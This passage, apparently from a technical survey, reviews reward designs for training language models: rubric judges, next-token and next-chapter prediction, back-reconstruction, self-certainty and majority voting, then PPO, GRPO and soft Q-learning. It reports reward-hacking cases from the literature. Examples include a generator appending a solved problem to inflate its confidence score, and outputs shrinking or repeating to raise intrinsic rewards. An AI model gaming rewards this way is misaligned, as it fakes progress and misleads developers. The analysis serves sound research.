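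*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI. The main difference is that Constitutional AI applied one set of principles to everything, while a rubric usually lists criteria for one prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. One question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven items:

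- Two essential items: using the right formula, and recommending about 150 milliequivalents.
- Three important items: explaining why the first correction is only partial, showing the calculation, and using the patient's own measurements.
- One optional item, on interpreting a blood test.
- One pitfall: failing to mention the danger of correcting too quickly.

The judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

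r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3, so an answer that gives the right formula, the right dose and a warning about speed, but meets no other item, earns 2.9 / 5.3, or about 0.55. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to 0 to 1. This version did better overall than the weighted sum.

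The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The baseline used the same judge and the same 1-to-10 scale without a rubric. Rubrics improved on it by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains. A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

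| What the generator trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

For a task with no approved outputs, the relevant comparison is between 23.9% and 32.0%, a large gain from rubrics that needed no reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues also say that even their weakest rubrics "significantly" beat a judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. HealthBench probably also overstates the method's benefit, because it scores answers with rubrics and the same model was the judge in training and in the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more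 independent evidence.

Rubrics written for each question did better than fixed criteria, such as "the response is concise", applied to every prompt. The hand-chosen importance labels seem to matter less. In another comparison, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls, which describe mistakes a response might make, left it unchanged. The researchers suspect the pitfalls didn't help because a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make.

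The best argument for rubrics is that anyone can read them, see why a text scored badly and change an item. They also make weak judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, switching from plain ratings to rubrics raised the trained generator's score by 4.7 points. But the judge still has to apply each item correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three much stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and most of its errors were marking criteria as met when the majority had marked them as unmet. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, agreed on 92% of both. The generator can learn to exploit such errors during training, along with anything the rubric leaves out.

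People write the reference answers or rubrics, decide which criteria are essential, and supply the preferences used to train the judge. Some newer methods reduce how much of the answers or rubrics people have to write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes QuRL, which extracts criteria for each question from web pages. It also describes work that found a mixture of rubric and program-checked rewards better than either alone. In other systems that Yang and colleagues survey, a model keeps revising the rubrics as the generator changes, or the same model writes the texts and judges them. They note that many self-judging systems still rely on human-written prompts, grading formats or initial training examples.

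### Predicting text that already exists

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI feedback for only replacing human labels with teacher models or rules. Raw text can provide a reward without a judge, because each document already shows what comes next. In ordinary training, the model predicts this directly. Several methods from 2025 let the model reason first, and reward the reasoning if it leads to a better prediction.

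*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, known as RPT. The generator reads part of a document, writes some reasoning and guesses the next token. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the document exactly and 0 otherwise. Exact matching makes the reward hard to exploit, but the method takes a lot of compute because the generator writes eight separate chains of reasoning for every token it trains on. The researchers used a small model to skip tokens that were easy to predict.

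The experiment started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model got 20.4% of the hardest tokens right when predicting directly, but only 1.4% when it had to reason first. Training raised the second figure to 23.8%. Most of that rise made up for the accuracy lost by reasoning first, so the gain of about three points over direct prediction is more informative. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with written solutions, which are very close to labelled data even though nobody labelled them for this purpose.

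RLP, from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaces the all-or-nothing score with a graded one. The generator writes a chain of reasoning c, and the reward is the increase in the log-probability of the next token x:

r(c) = log p(x | s, c) − log p̄(x | s)

The second term comes from p̄, a slowly updated average of the generator's recent versions, which predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the correct token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Every token can therefore provide some signal, so there is no need to filter out the easy ones. p̄ has to lag slightly behind the generator, because the difference would shrink towards zero if the two models matched exactly. It still has to be updated, or it would soon be too weak for a fair comparison.

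Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried RLP on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It raised the model's average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same amount of text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the RLP model led the ordinary one by 2.6 points. To match RLP's far greater computing per token, the researchers also gave ordinary training 35 times as much text, and RLP still scored about five points higher. RLP also worked on plain web pages, so it depends less than RPT on written solutions. In a comparison with equal computing, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. However, that test started from a model with no special training in reasoning, while RPT's developers had started from one that could already reason.

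The target can be longer than a token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the generator predict whole sentences, after some supervised training in following instructions. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, go as far as the next chapter of a novel. Their generator reads summaries of the story so far and writes a plan for the chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter that the author actually wrote:

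I = 100 · (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

An improvement below 0.05% gets no reward, and the reward rises in steps to 1 at an improvement of 2%. Before training, the average plan fell short of even the lowest threshold and made the prediction slightly worse.

Human readers preferred the resulting chapters on almost every measure, especially in science fiction and fantasy. This is better evidence than lower perplexity because it tests the reward's underlying assumption that a plan is good if it makes a good chapter more predictable. One weakness of the reward is that a plan might score well by making almost any chapter more predictable. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) addresses this by reducing the reward when the plan also makes a random chapter from another book more likely.

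Gurung and Lapata describe their books as unlabelled, but their data relies on a lot of human work. Professional authors wrote the 30 novels, someone selected them, and a study-guide company supplied the chapter summaries, including a synopsis of the next chapter. Prediction rewards are a good choice when plenty of text shows the kind of result a developer wants and the aim is to improve the reasoning or planning behind it. They help much less when no such text exists, such as when the developer wants inputs that make a new model fail.

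### Reconstructing the input from the output

A good translation from English into German should allow someone to recover the English. Dual learning turns this into a reward by translating the output back and comparing the result with the original. It needs no reference translation, but it works only when the output preserves almost everything in the input. The answer to a maths problem doesn't preserve enough to reconstruct the question. For example, nobody could tell from the answer 8 that the question was about the total number of balls in a box with 3 red balls and 5 blue ones.

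DuPO, the method of She and colleagues, reconstructs only part of the input. It hides one component, such as the 5, and asks the model to recover it from the answer and the rest of the question: there are 3 red balls and 8 in total, so how many are blue? An answer of 8 gives back 5 and earns a reward. An answer of 9 gives 6 and doesn't. In general, the reward is proportional to

exp(−λ · d)

where d is the distance between the hidden component and its reconstruction, and λ sets how strictly to punish a mismatch. For translation, the distance can come from BLEU. For mathematics, the values either match or they don't.

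She and colleagues applied this to a strong 7-billion-parameter translation model. Across 756 language combinations, its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. Human raters judged its translations roughly as good as those of much larger models. In mathematics, the average gain across four competition benchmarks was 6.4 points. Using reconstruction only to choose among finished answers, without training, added 9.3 points, so reconstruction does help identify correct answers.

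Reconstruction can still penalise a correct output or reward a wrong one. She and colleagues give the example of a correct German translation that loses reward because the back-translation has "fast" where the original had "quick". Rewarding a wrong output is more serious. Suppose the model misreads "total" as "how many more blue than red" and answers 2. If it then makes the same mistake in reverse, it adds 2 to 3, recovers the 5 and gets full reward for a wrong answer. This can happen because reconstruction tests whether the two steps are consistent with each other, and the same model carries out both.

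DuPO relies on human judgement to choose which part of the input to hide. The hidden part has to be recoverable, and only one value should fit, or a correct answer may go unrewarded. The researchers also collected 7,000 pairs of translated sentences for the translation experiments. DuPO is best suited to tasks where inputs are plentiful, reference answers are scarce, and a correct output leaves enough information to recover something specific about the input. Summarization only partly meets the last condition, because a summary is meant to omit information.

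## Using the model's own confidence or agreement as the reward

An intrinsic reward uses only the generator's own probabilities or the agreement among its samples. Every reward so far has used evidence from outside the generator's answers, such as a formula, another model, a stored text or part of the question. Training with an intrinsic reward needs questions but no reference answers, checker or judge. The method assumes that the answers a model is most confident about are usually right.

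*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 64 times. Its most frequent answers were generally right and its rare ones were mostly wrong, but for answers in between, frequency was a poor guide to correctness.

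### Certainty and agreement

Certainty rewards measure how concentrated the generator's probabilities are. At each position t, the generator computes a distribution pₜ over its whole vocabulary. A text y with T tokens can then get any of these scores:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U‖pₜ) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(pₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
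| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) |

U is the uniform distribution, which makes every token equally likely. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. If a vocabulary has four equally likely tokens, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and entropy falls to 0.17. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, so all of its rise comes from the three unlikely tokens.

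Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. The generator writes N texts, a program extracts the final answer from each, and a\* is the answer that occurs most often:

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is a\*, and 0 otherwise

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this reward in *TTRL* under the name test-time reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 texts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The vote is usually called a "majority vote", although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays or code. EMPO, a softer version described by He and colleagues, groups texts by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group.

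### The first results

TTRL trains the model on the test questions, with the answers hidden. The table shows accuracy before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
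| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as high as when it trained on the test's correct answers. Its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 29.1 to 27.7.

The method worked on AIME even though the vote was often wrong. At the start, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten samples contain 12 twice, 15 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of zero.

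This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a high share of correct rewards doesn't mean that training is moving towards the right answer. In the example, seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the only answer that earns a positive reward is wrong. The correct answer scores below the average, so training makes it less likely.

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty as its only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained on the true answers or on majority votes:

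| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the last two columns are code tests. Self-certainty scored slightly lower on mathematics but much higher on code, which none of the models had been trained on.

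Zhao and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the generator learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. This behaviour didn't appear when the current generator computed the score, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking. Longer experiments by other groups don't support such a general conclusion.

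### Why the reward amplifies what is already there

He and colleagues show mathematically what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Let p be the share of the generator's texts that end in the most common answer. Those texts get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. With the current generator as the reference model, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each rewarded text by e^(1/β) and then rescales the total to one. The new share is

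p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the denominator:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so if that answer starts with a share of 0.40, its share rises to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right. If it is right, a model that was right 40% of the time is now right 93% of the time, without having learned any new mathematics. If the most common answer is wrong and the right one starts with a share of 0.35, three updates reduce the right answer's share to 0.04. He et al. call this process "sharpening".

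Certainty rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole text under the current generator, the same formula gives a new distribution proportional to π(y)^(1 + 1/β). At β = 1, each update squares every probability, then rescales them to sum to 1. A text that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely after one update and sixteen times after two.

He and colleagues state a theorem that the share of the most common answer converges to 1. It assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that every update raises its share. These two assumptions aren't enough by themselves, because real updates move only part of the way to the ideal, and a share that always rises could still level off below 1. The derivation also resets the reference model at every update. With a frozen reference model and β = 1, the share would stop at 0.64. In practice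 the difference hardly matters, because β is usually tiny. Intuitor's default is 0.005, so the factor e^(1/β) is e²⁰⁰.

Sharpening the answers to each question separately also can't explain one of TTRL's results. After training on AMC, a small Qwen model's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. If training only made the model always give its initial majority answer, its accuracy could not exceed that of the initial vote. Training on one question must therefore change the answers to others.

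He et al. found an example of a model improving on other problems even though the reward usually favoured wrong answers on the problems it trained on. They trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, and tracked two problems it wasn't training on. The model went from getting both wrong to getting both right. The test was small, and the model had also learned to solve both problems when it trained on them directly.

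### Gains followed by decline

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. Training with majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

In tests of five intrinsic rewards, nearly every setting of the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), batch size, KL penalty and number of samples eventually led to a decline. Even with all the choices that had made training more stable, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

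The rewards failed in three ways:

- Gradual decline. Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data.
- Ever shorter answers. Sequence probability multiplies numbers below one, so it favours short texts. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003.
- Repetition. Negative entropy and average log-probability are averages over tokens. A phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average.

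In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. They checked whether the answer was right when the model always chose the most probable next token. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had started with. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

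Two other studies found the same rise and fall. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three certainty rewards on three base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then declined to below its starting point. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that self-certainty training collapsed and that, with majority voting, reward spiked and then accuracy dropped.

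Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including two of Intuitor's developers, extended the comparison to programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four certainty rewards and, for comparison, with rewards from running tests. On LiveCodeBench, the score with negative entropy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while the score with the test-based reward reached 15.4% after 100. Scores with all four certainty rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score with self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200.

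By step 100, the average answer under the certainty rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition had risen at least tenfold. With test-based rewards, the average answer was still about 5,300 tokens. Starting with self-certainty and then switching to test-based rewards gave no significant advantage over using test-based rewards throughout.

The studies agree that certainty rewards bring early gains that don't last, but they disagree about how and when training fails. He et al. suggest that averaging over length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but all four rewards used by Jin et al. were averages, and the answers still became much shorter. He et al. also argue that the model largely determines when collapse happens. But the model that collapsed on code had been stable when they trained it on mathematics with majority votes, so the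 task and the reward must matter too.

The timing of a collapse could help developers choose a model to train. For seven models, He and colleagues recorded the step at which less than 1% of majority-vote rewards were correct. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and recording the step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The researchers say the measurement needs no true answers, but their own definition requires checking whether rewards are correct, which can't be done without true answers.

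### Why small sets of questions are safer

Training with majority voting as the reward can be stable when the set of problems is small. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The pattern held when they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds.

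They hypothesise that a model can memorise its answers to 32 problems without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half the figure for 512 problems. That is a fairly small difference to explain such different outcomes.

Test-time training is a natural use for intrinsic rewards because a test usually has few questions. When He et al. trained with these rewards on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024.

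"Safe" here means that the model doesn't lose its general ability. It can still become certain of a wrong answer to a question it is training on. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a popular wrong answer that gains votes in every round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool before they count. It is also hard to know in advance which votes to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

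He et al. also trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was initially wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes were correct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, so correct votes can't have been the main source of the improvement.

### How much of the early gain is formatting

A mathematics test usually requires the final answer in a particular format, such as inside a box. A model that solves the problem but forgets the box gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by checking Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 with and without regard to format:

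| Training steps | Right answers | Right answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The paper reports a final count of 235 correct answers, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 correct and 235 wrong, so it seems to have swapped the two counts. In the first 20 steps, the official score rose by 28 entirely because of formatting, while the number of problems the model actually solved fell by two.

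Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to a loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often come before the model rechecks an earlier step. Models tend to be uncertain at these points, so rewarding certainty discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 training steps. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from certainty rewards, which makes sense if most of the gain comes from learning the format.

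The original papers also contain signs that some of the improvement came from fixing how the models answered, not from better mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller model in the Intuitor experiments, scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, and 71.1% afterwards. In the TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 32.5% of the second-hardest. A model limited mainly by its mathematical ability would do best on the easiest problems. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its answers to them were about a quarter as long on average.

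### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Misleading gains can also come from sources other than formatting. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
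| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than the coin toss, so most of the gain can't be credited to the vote.

The result depends heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than any other reward.

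A reward decided by a coin toss shouldn't teach a model anything, because it is independent of the text the model writes, so the basic policy-gradient update averages to zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gains seen when models are trained with such random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO, the group-relative algorithm they used, limits the change one update can make to a token's probability. They argue that this limit favours behaviour that is already common. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code that it can't run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%.

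More frequent use of code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have raised the total from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using code every time would have raised it to 60.9%. Training with coin tosses as the reward raised it to 70.8%, so answers with code, answers without it, or both must also have become more accurate.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen model had already seen MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, the rate was zero for both. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, rewarding correct answers steadily improved accuracy, random rewards made training unstable without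 reliably improving accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score.

Memorisation probably isn't the full explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 models with random rewards and finds that the effect depends on the starting model and the information in the prompt. Its explanation is that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that a prompt can already elicit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence and considers the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and algorithm settings. It also lists a third explanation, that strong models can improve under random rewards whether or not the test was in their training data.

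Whatever the explanation, a large gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good. TTRL's most striking result, the jump from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, is such a gain, since it came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its gains on Llama and Mistral models are better evidence, but when Shao and colleagues tested TTRL on several model families, it often failed to help models other than Qwen.

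A reported gain depends on the starting score as much as on the final one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random reward as a control. A fair test of an intrinsic reward would do all of this and use questions written after the model's training data was collected.

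### Asking the model to check its answers

He et al. tested self-verification as an alternative. They prompt the generator to write an answer, then prompt it again to judge whether that answer is correct, and use its yes or no as the reward. This reward can be more informative than confidence when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. When trained on 4,000 of these puzzles, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters both did much better with self-verification as the reward than with average log-probability.

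The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, when the model started to exploit its own checking. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to over 80%. Training worked with both checking prompts for this version but with only one for the base version, so the method depends on the model understanding what it has to check.

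Countdown is well suited to self-checking because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic, which a short program could do perfectly. The experiment doesn't show that a model can reliably check its own answers when no such program exists. In those tasks, the same misunderstanding could lead a model to give a wrong answer and then judge it correct. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence.

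## Choosing the training algorithm

Every reward described so far produces a number, which the training algorithm must use to update the generator. This is difficult for two reasons. First, the reward usually comes only after the last token, so a 200-token text gets one number for 200 choices, and the algorithm has to determine which choices contributed to it. Second, each token is chosen from tens of thousands, and the generator tries only a few of them at any given position.

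The basic policy-gradient update compares a text's reward with a baseline. The difference is the advantage, and the two most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and video games. It makes several passes over each batch of samples, which saves sampling but carries a risk, because after the first pass the samples come from an outdated policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the text was written, and maximises

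min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39.

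PPO computes advantages using a second network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, that token gets credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that this network is usually about as large as the generator and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. Liu and colleagues add that the network's errors make training unstable on long texts.

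### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares texts with each other:

1. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of G texts.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. Each text's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. Every token in the text gets that advantage, and training raises PPO's clipped objective minus a KL penalty.

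In full, the objective is the average, over the tokens of each text and then over the texts, of

min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · ( π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 )

where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the generator and the reference model. The last bracket is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its average over the generator's own samples is the KL divergence. If training has doubled a token's probability, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

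*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and β = 0.04 on about 144,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test. Training made only one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the clipping had no effect.

Suppose a group has 16 texts, of which 2 succeed with a reward of 1 and 14 fail with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.33 = −0.38. If 14 texts had succeeded instead, each success would get +0.38 and each failure −2.65, since the rarer result always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value.

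The generator learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and such groups are common when success is rare. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that a group of 16 contains no success is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. With groups of 64 it is still 53%. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. This prevents the other groups from diluting an update, but at a 1% success rate the generator has to write about seven groups of 16 to get a useful one. Useful groups become more common as training succeeds. In a red-teaming experiment with groups of 16, their share rose from 39% to 89% as the attacker's success rate rose from 4% to 40% (Tava, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, 2026).

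GRPO also gives every step in a solution the same credit, so if a solution has nine good steps and one fatal mistake, training discourages all ten. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which another model scores each step, but that model has to be trained too. Because GRPO divides by each text's length, a token in a failed 1,000-token text gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed 100-token text, which can push the generator towards long wrong answers. Tava divides by a constant instead.

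### Soft Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if the model adds token a to the text s. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the best estimate for the following token. Guo and colleagues explain that this works badly for text because there is no real reward until the last token, so most updates only move one estimate towards another. Each update also changes the value of only one token out of perhaps 10,000.

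They borrowed a remedy from robotics, soft Q-learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. With that bonus, the best policy is

π\*(a | s) = exp Q\*(s, a) / Σ exp Q\*(s, a′)

A language model turns its raw scores, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which soft Q-learning also uses to turn Q-values into action probabilities. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values, which lets them train an ordinary language model without changing its design. The value of a partial text s is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over every possible next token a.

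At the optimum, a "path consistency" equation links each token to the next. Leaving out the discount factor, it is

V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁) = rₜ − log π\*(aₜ | sₜ)

Adding up this equation from position t to the end cancels all the values in between. If the only reward is r at the end, what remains is

V\*(sₜ) = r − log π\*(rest of the text | sₜ)

In the earlier example of a generator with three possible texts, A has a reward of 0 and B and C each have a reward of 1. The value at the start is log(1 + e + e), or about 1.86. The best policy writes B 42% of the time, and 1 − log 0.42 is about 1.86. It writes A 16% of the time, and 0 − log 0.16 is also about 1.86, so the equation holds for bad texts as well as good ones. B and C are equally likely, although the reference model in that example was twice as likely to write B as C, because the bonus here rewards randomness, not closeness to the reference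 model.

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at every position, with a slowly updated copy of the model supplying V. This has three advantages:

- The final reward reaches every token at once. With the one-step equation alone it moves back one token per update, as Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, point out. Guo and colleagues train on both versions together.
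- The term log π depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so each update adjusts all of them.
- The equation holds for any text, whoever wrote it. Training can use existing text, another model's output and fresh samples, whereas a policy gradient needs the generator's own samples or a correction for using others.

The randomness bonus applies to gibberish too, so the reward has to be large enough to outweigh it. If only one of 10⁴⁰ possible texts is good and the rest have zero reward, the good one needs a reward above 92 to be more likely than all the others combined. Guo and colleagues tried reward scales from 1 to 1,000 and found soft Q-learning much less sensitive to scale than policy gradient, which tended to collapse at unsuitable scales.

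When small models were trained from random parameters on a standard task with reference outputs, soft Q-learning scored 41.7 on BLEU, the same as maximum likelihood. Policy gradient on its own scored zero.

### Three tasks from 2021

Guo and colleagues then tried three tasks that had no clean examples. In all three, they first trained the policy-gradient baseline by maximum likelihood on whatever text was available.

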